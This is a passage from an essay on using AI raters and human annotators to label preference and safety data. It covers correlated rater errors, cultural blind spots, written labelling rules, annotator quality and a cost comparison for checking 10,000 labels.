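With so few pairs, the difference between 77.4 and 57.9 per cent could be chance. There is better evidence that people also tend to agree on pairs where the AI raters are unanimous, since the difference between 31 and 19 pairs was statistically significant (p = 0.027). This makes a split vote less useful for deciding which pairs to send to people. Sending them every split pair would mean human labels for 40 per cent of the data, and people would disagree on many of those pairs too, so one extra human label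 would settle little. Discarding the split pairs is cheaper, but it removes the disputed cases from training, including any that divide people by culture.

In a separate comparison with an existing set of human judgements, keeping only the pairs on which all three AI raters agreed improved the match slightly. Individual raters matched the human judgements on 75.5 to 80.5 per cent of all pairs, and their majority vote matched on 79.0 per cent. On the pairs where all three agreed, they matched on 83.1 per cent.

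These figures also show that the raters tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be right on about 46 per cent of pairs and all wrong on about 1 per cent, so only about 2 per cent of the unanimous labels would be wrong. In fact, 16.9 per cent of the unanimous labels disagreed with the human label. Some of those human labels were probably mistaken or close calls, which would count against all three raters at once. Even so, unanimity is much weaker evidence here than agreement among three independent raters would be.

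In the extreme case, all three raters share a blind spot. If none of them flags jasmine as a cheerful city smell in an Indonesian story, they may unanimously prefer that story for its livelier prose. The filter then marks the label as one of its most reliable, and a developer who sends only split votes to people never shows the pair to an Indonesian reader. A fourth rater helps only if it has learned something the others haven't. Models from different companies may still have been trained on much the same text, and in earlier comparisons, AI raters agreed with each other more closely than with people on both local harms and written customs.

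### Writing the missing standard down

People can also contribute by stating the standard instead of applying it to each response themselves. They can break a broad judgement into small statements that a rater can check, such as "the refusal contains an apology". OpenAI's rule-based rewards, a method for safety training published in 2024, work this way. People write and test the rules, and the AI rater applies them to as many responses as the developer wants.

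Ryu and colleagues similarly broke up the judgement of grammar. Their AI raters received a list of the errors in each original sentence and decided whether each correction had fixed them. The raters also compared the two corrections separately on grammar, faithfulness to the original meaning and fluency. On the unanimous pairs, the AI labels matched the human consensus on grammar in 12 of 13 cases, on faithfulness in 21 of 25 and on fluency in 22 of 29. The samples are tiny, but the order makes sense because grammar has explicit rules, while fluency depends more on what sounds natural to a particular reader.

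Small statements make a disagreement easier to trace because a developer can see which one caused it. But they cover only what their writers thought of. An answer can satisfy every statement on a list and still offend, just as a story can pass a check against a documented custom and still have many other faults.

Communities that know the customs could help write the rules, much as Bai and colleagues suggested for their own principles. A practical starting point would be the explanations that local readers give when they mark faults. If a Bangladeshi reader objects to a coffee shop in a story because the character would more likely go to a roadside tea stall, that explanation can go into the policy.

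A rule about local culture can be applied too widely. For example, a rule that characters in Bangladesh always meet at tea stalls would be wrong for a story about wealthy students in Dhaka. Local readers know roughly when the exception applies, but they may struggle to state it until they see a story that gets it wrong. They may also disagree with each other about it. A policy that records only the majority's answer would leave out the minority's views, as majority votes do, and the AI rater would then apply that answer to every response.

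A developer can estimate how much of local readers' knowledge is still missing from the written policy. After one group of local readers has helped draft the policy, a second group marks faults in new responses, and the AI rater does the same with the policy in its prompt. The faults that only the people mark show what the policy lacks or what the AI rater fails to apply. Some of these faults will suggest new rules. Others, such as a wrong tone in a particular conversation, may never fit a rule that works elsewhere, so the developer still needs people to read the responses for them. Adding rules also has a drawback, because AI raters get worse at applying policies that are long and complicated.

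### Practical limits of human labelling

All these methods assume that a human label is better than the AI label it replaces. Whether it is better depends a great deal on how the annotators work. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of response pairs under different conditions. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. With AI-written notes on the task and the qualities to look for, the gain was 1.1 points. With the full set of instructions, which required a web search for factual claims and allowed help from AI assistants, the gain was 3.2 points.

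The three sets initially differed slightly in quality, by up to 0.6 points, so the gap between the first two results may not mean much. The third result is clearly better. A developer who pays for quick choices between two responses may therefore get little more from people than from an AI rater. The best human labels in this experiment also took more work and involved AI tools, which could reintroduce the AI's blind spots, for example if the AI's notes direct the annotator's attention to the prose and away from the setting.

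*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that, without monitoring, annotators will give random labels to save effort. Such labels are hard to detect because two careful people can legitimately prefer different responses, and the quality of the final model is weak evidence of any one annotator's effort. Developers often compare annotators with each other instead. This can penalise an annotator who is the only member of their cultural group in the pool, because their considered objections may look careless.

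Recruiting raters from more places is harder than adding more raters. Saakyan and colleagues describe most human feedback datasets used to train models as geographically homogeneous. They also note that people with several nationalities may report the one that earns them the highest wages on crowd-work platforms, so a pool of raters can look more varied than it is.

Safety labelling also requires people to read harmful material. Routing reduces how much they read but removes much of the ordinary text in between, so their work can consist mostly of threats, abuse and descriptions of violence. Finding content that offends a particular group requires members of that group to read it. Limiting daily exposure and letting raters skip items can reduce the strain, but these measures raise the cost and leave gaps in the labels.

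### A labelling budget for 10,000 items

Suppose an AI rater labels 10,000 responses as safe or unsafe. About 1,000 of them are culturally sensitive, in line with the average of roughly 10 per cent that Saakyan and colleagues found, and the AI rater follows the majority and labels all 1,000 safe. The developer wants people from four cultural groups to check the labels. With three people from each group, the minimum in that study, each response needs 12 human labels.

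In this plan, people read only the responses that a tool flags. With a recall of 72 per cent, the tool flags 720 of the 1,000 sensitive responses. It also flags 28 per cent of the other 9,000, or 2,520, so only about 22 per cent of the flagged responses are sensitive, the same share as in the earlier example with 1,000 items. The table compares this plan with others at 67 cents a label, Lee and colleagues' 2023 estimate.

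| Plan | Responses people read | Human labels | Cost | Sensitive responses nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater alone | 0 | 0 | $0 | 1,000 |
| Random selection | 3,240 | 38,880 | $26,000 | 676 |
| Flagging tool | 3,240 | 38,880 | $26,000 | 280 |
| Flagging tool and random check | 3,540 | 42,480 | $28,500 | 268 |
| People read everything | 10,000 | 120,000 | $80,400 | 0 |

The tool finds more than twice as many sensitive responses as random selection for the same money, but it still misses 280. The true number of misses would be higher, because three people don't always represent their group. If each member of the offended group has an 80 per cent chance of objecting, a majority of three will object about 90 per cent of the time. The labels would then record about 645 of the 720 objections, and about 355 sensitive responses would be marked as safe.

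The random check in the fourth plan covers 300 of the 6,760 responses that the tool didn't flag. It finds only about 12 more sensitive ones, which hardly changes the total, but it lets the developer estimate how many remain undetected, in this case between about 160 and 460.

The table also leaves out the labels needed to train the tool. Saakyan and colleagues trained theirs on part of D3, a dataset with about 153,000 ratings, which is more than the 120,000 needed for people to label all 10,000 responses in the example. With only 12 ratings each, the 4,453 usable items in D3 would take about 53,000. Adding the 38,880 labels for the flagged responses brings the total to about 92,000, so on a single set of 10,000 responses the tool would save less than a quarter of the labels and still miss 280 sensitive responses. The saving grows if the developer can use the tool on more data of the same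 kind.

The 280 missed responses would do the most harm in training if they shared a cause, such as one custom the tool never learned. Most of the 12 or so found by the random check would then be about the same subject, and the developer could ask people from the group concerned to read every response on it.
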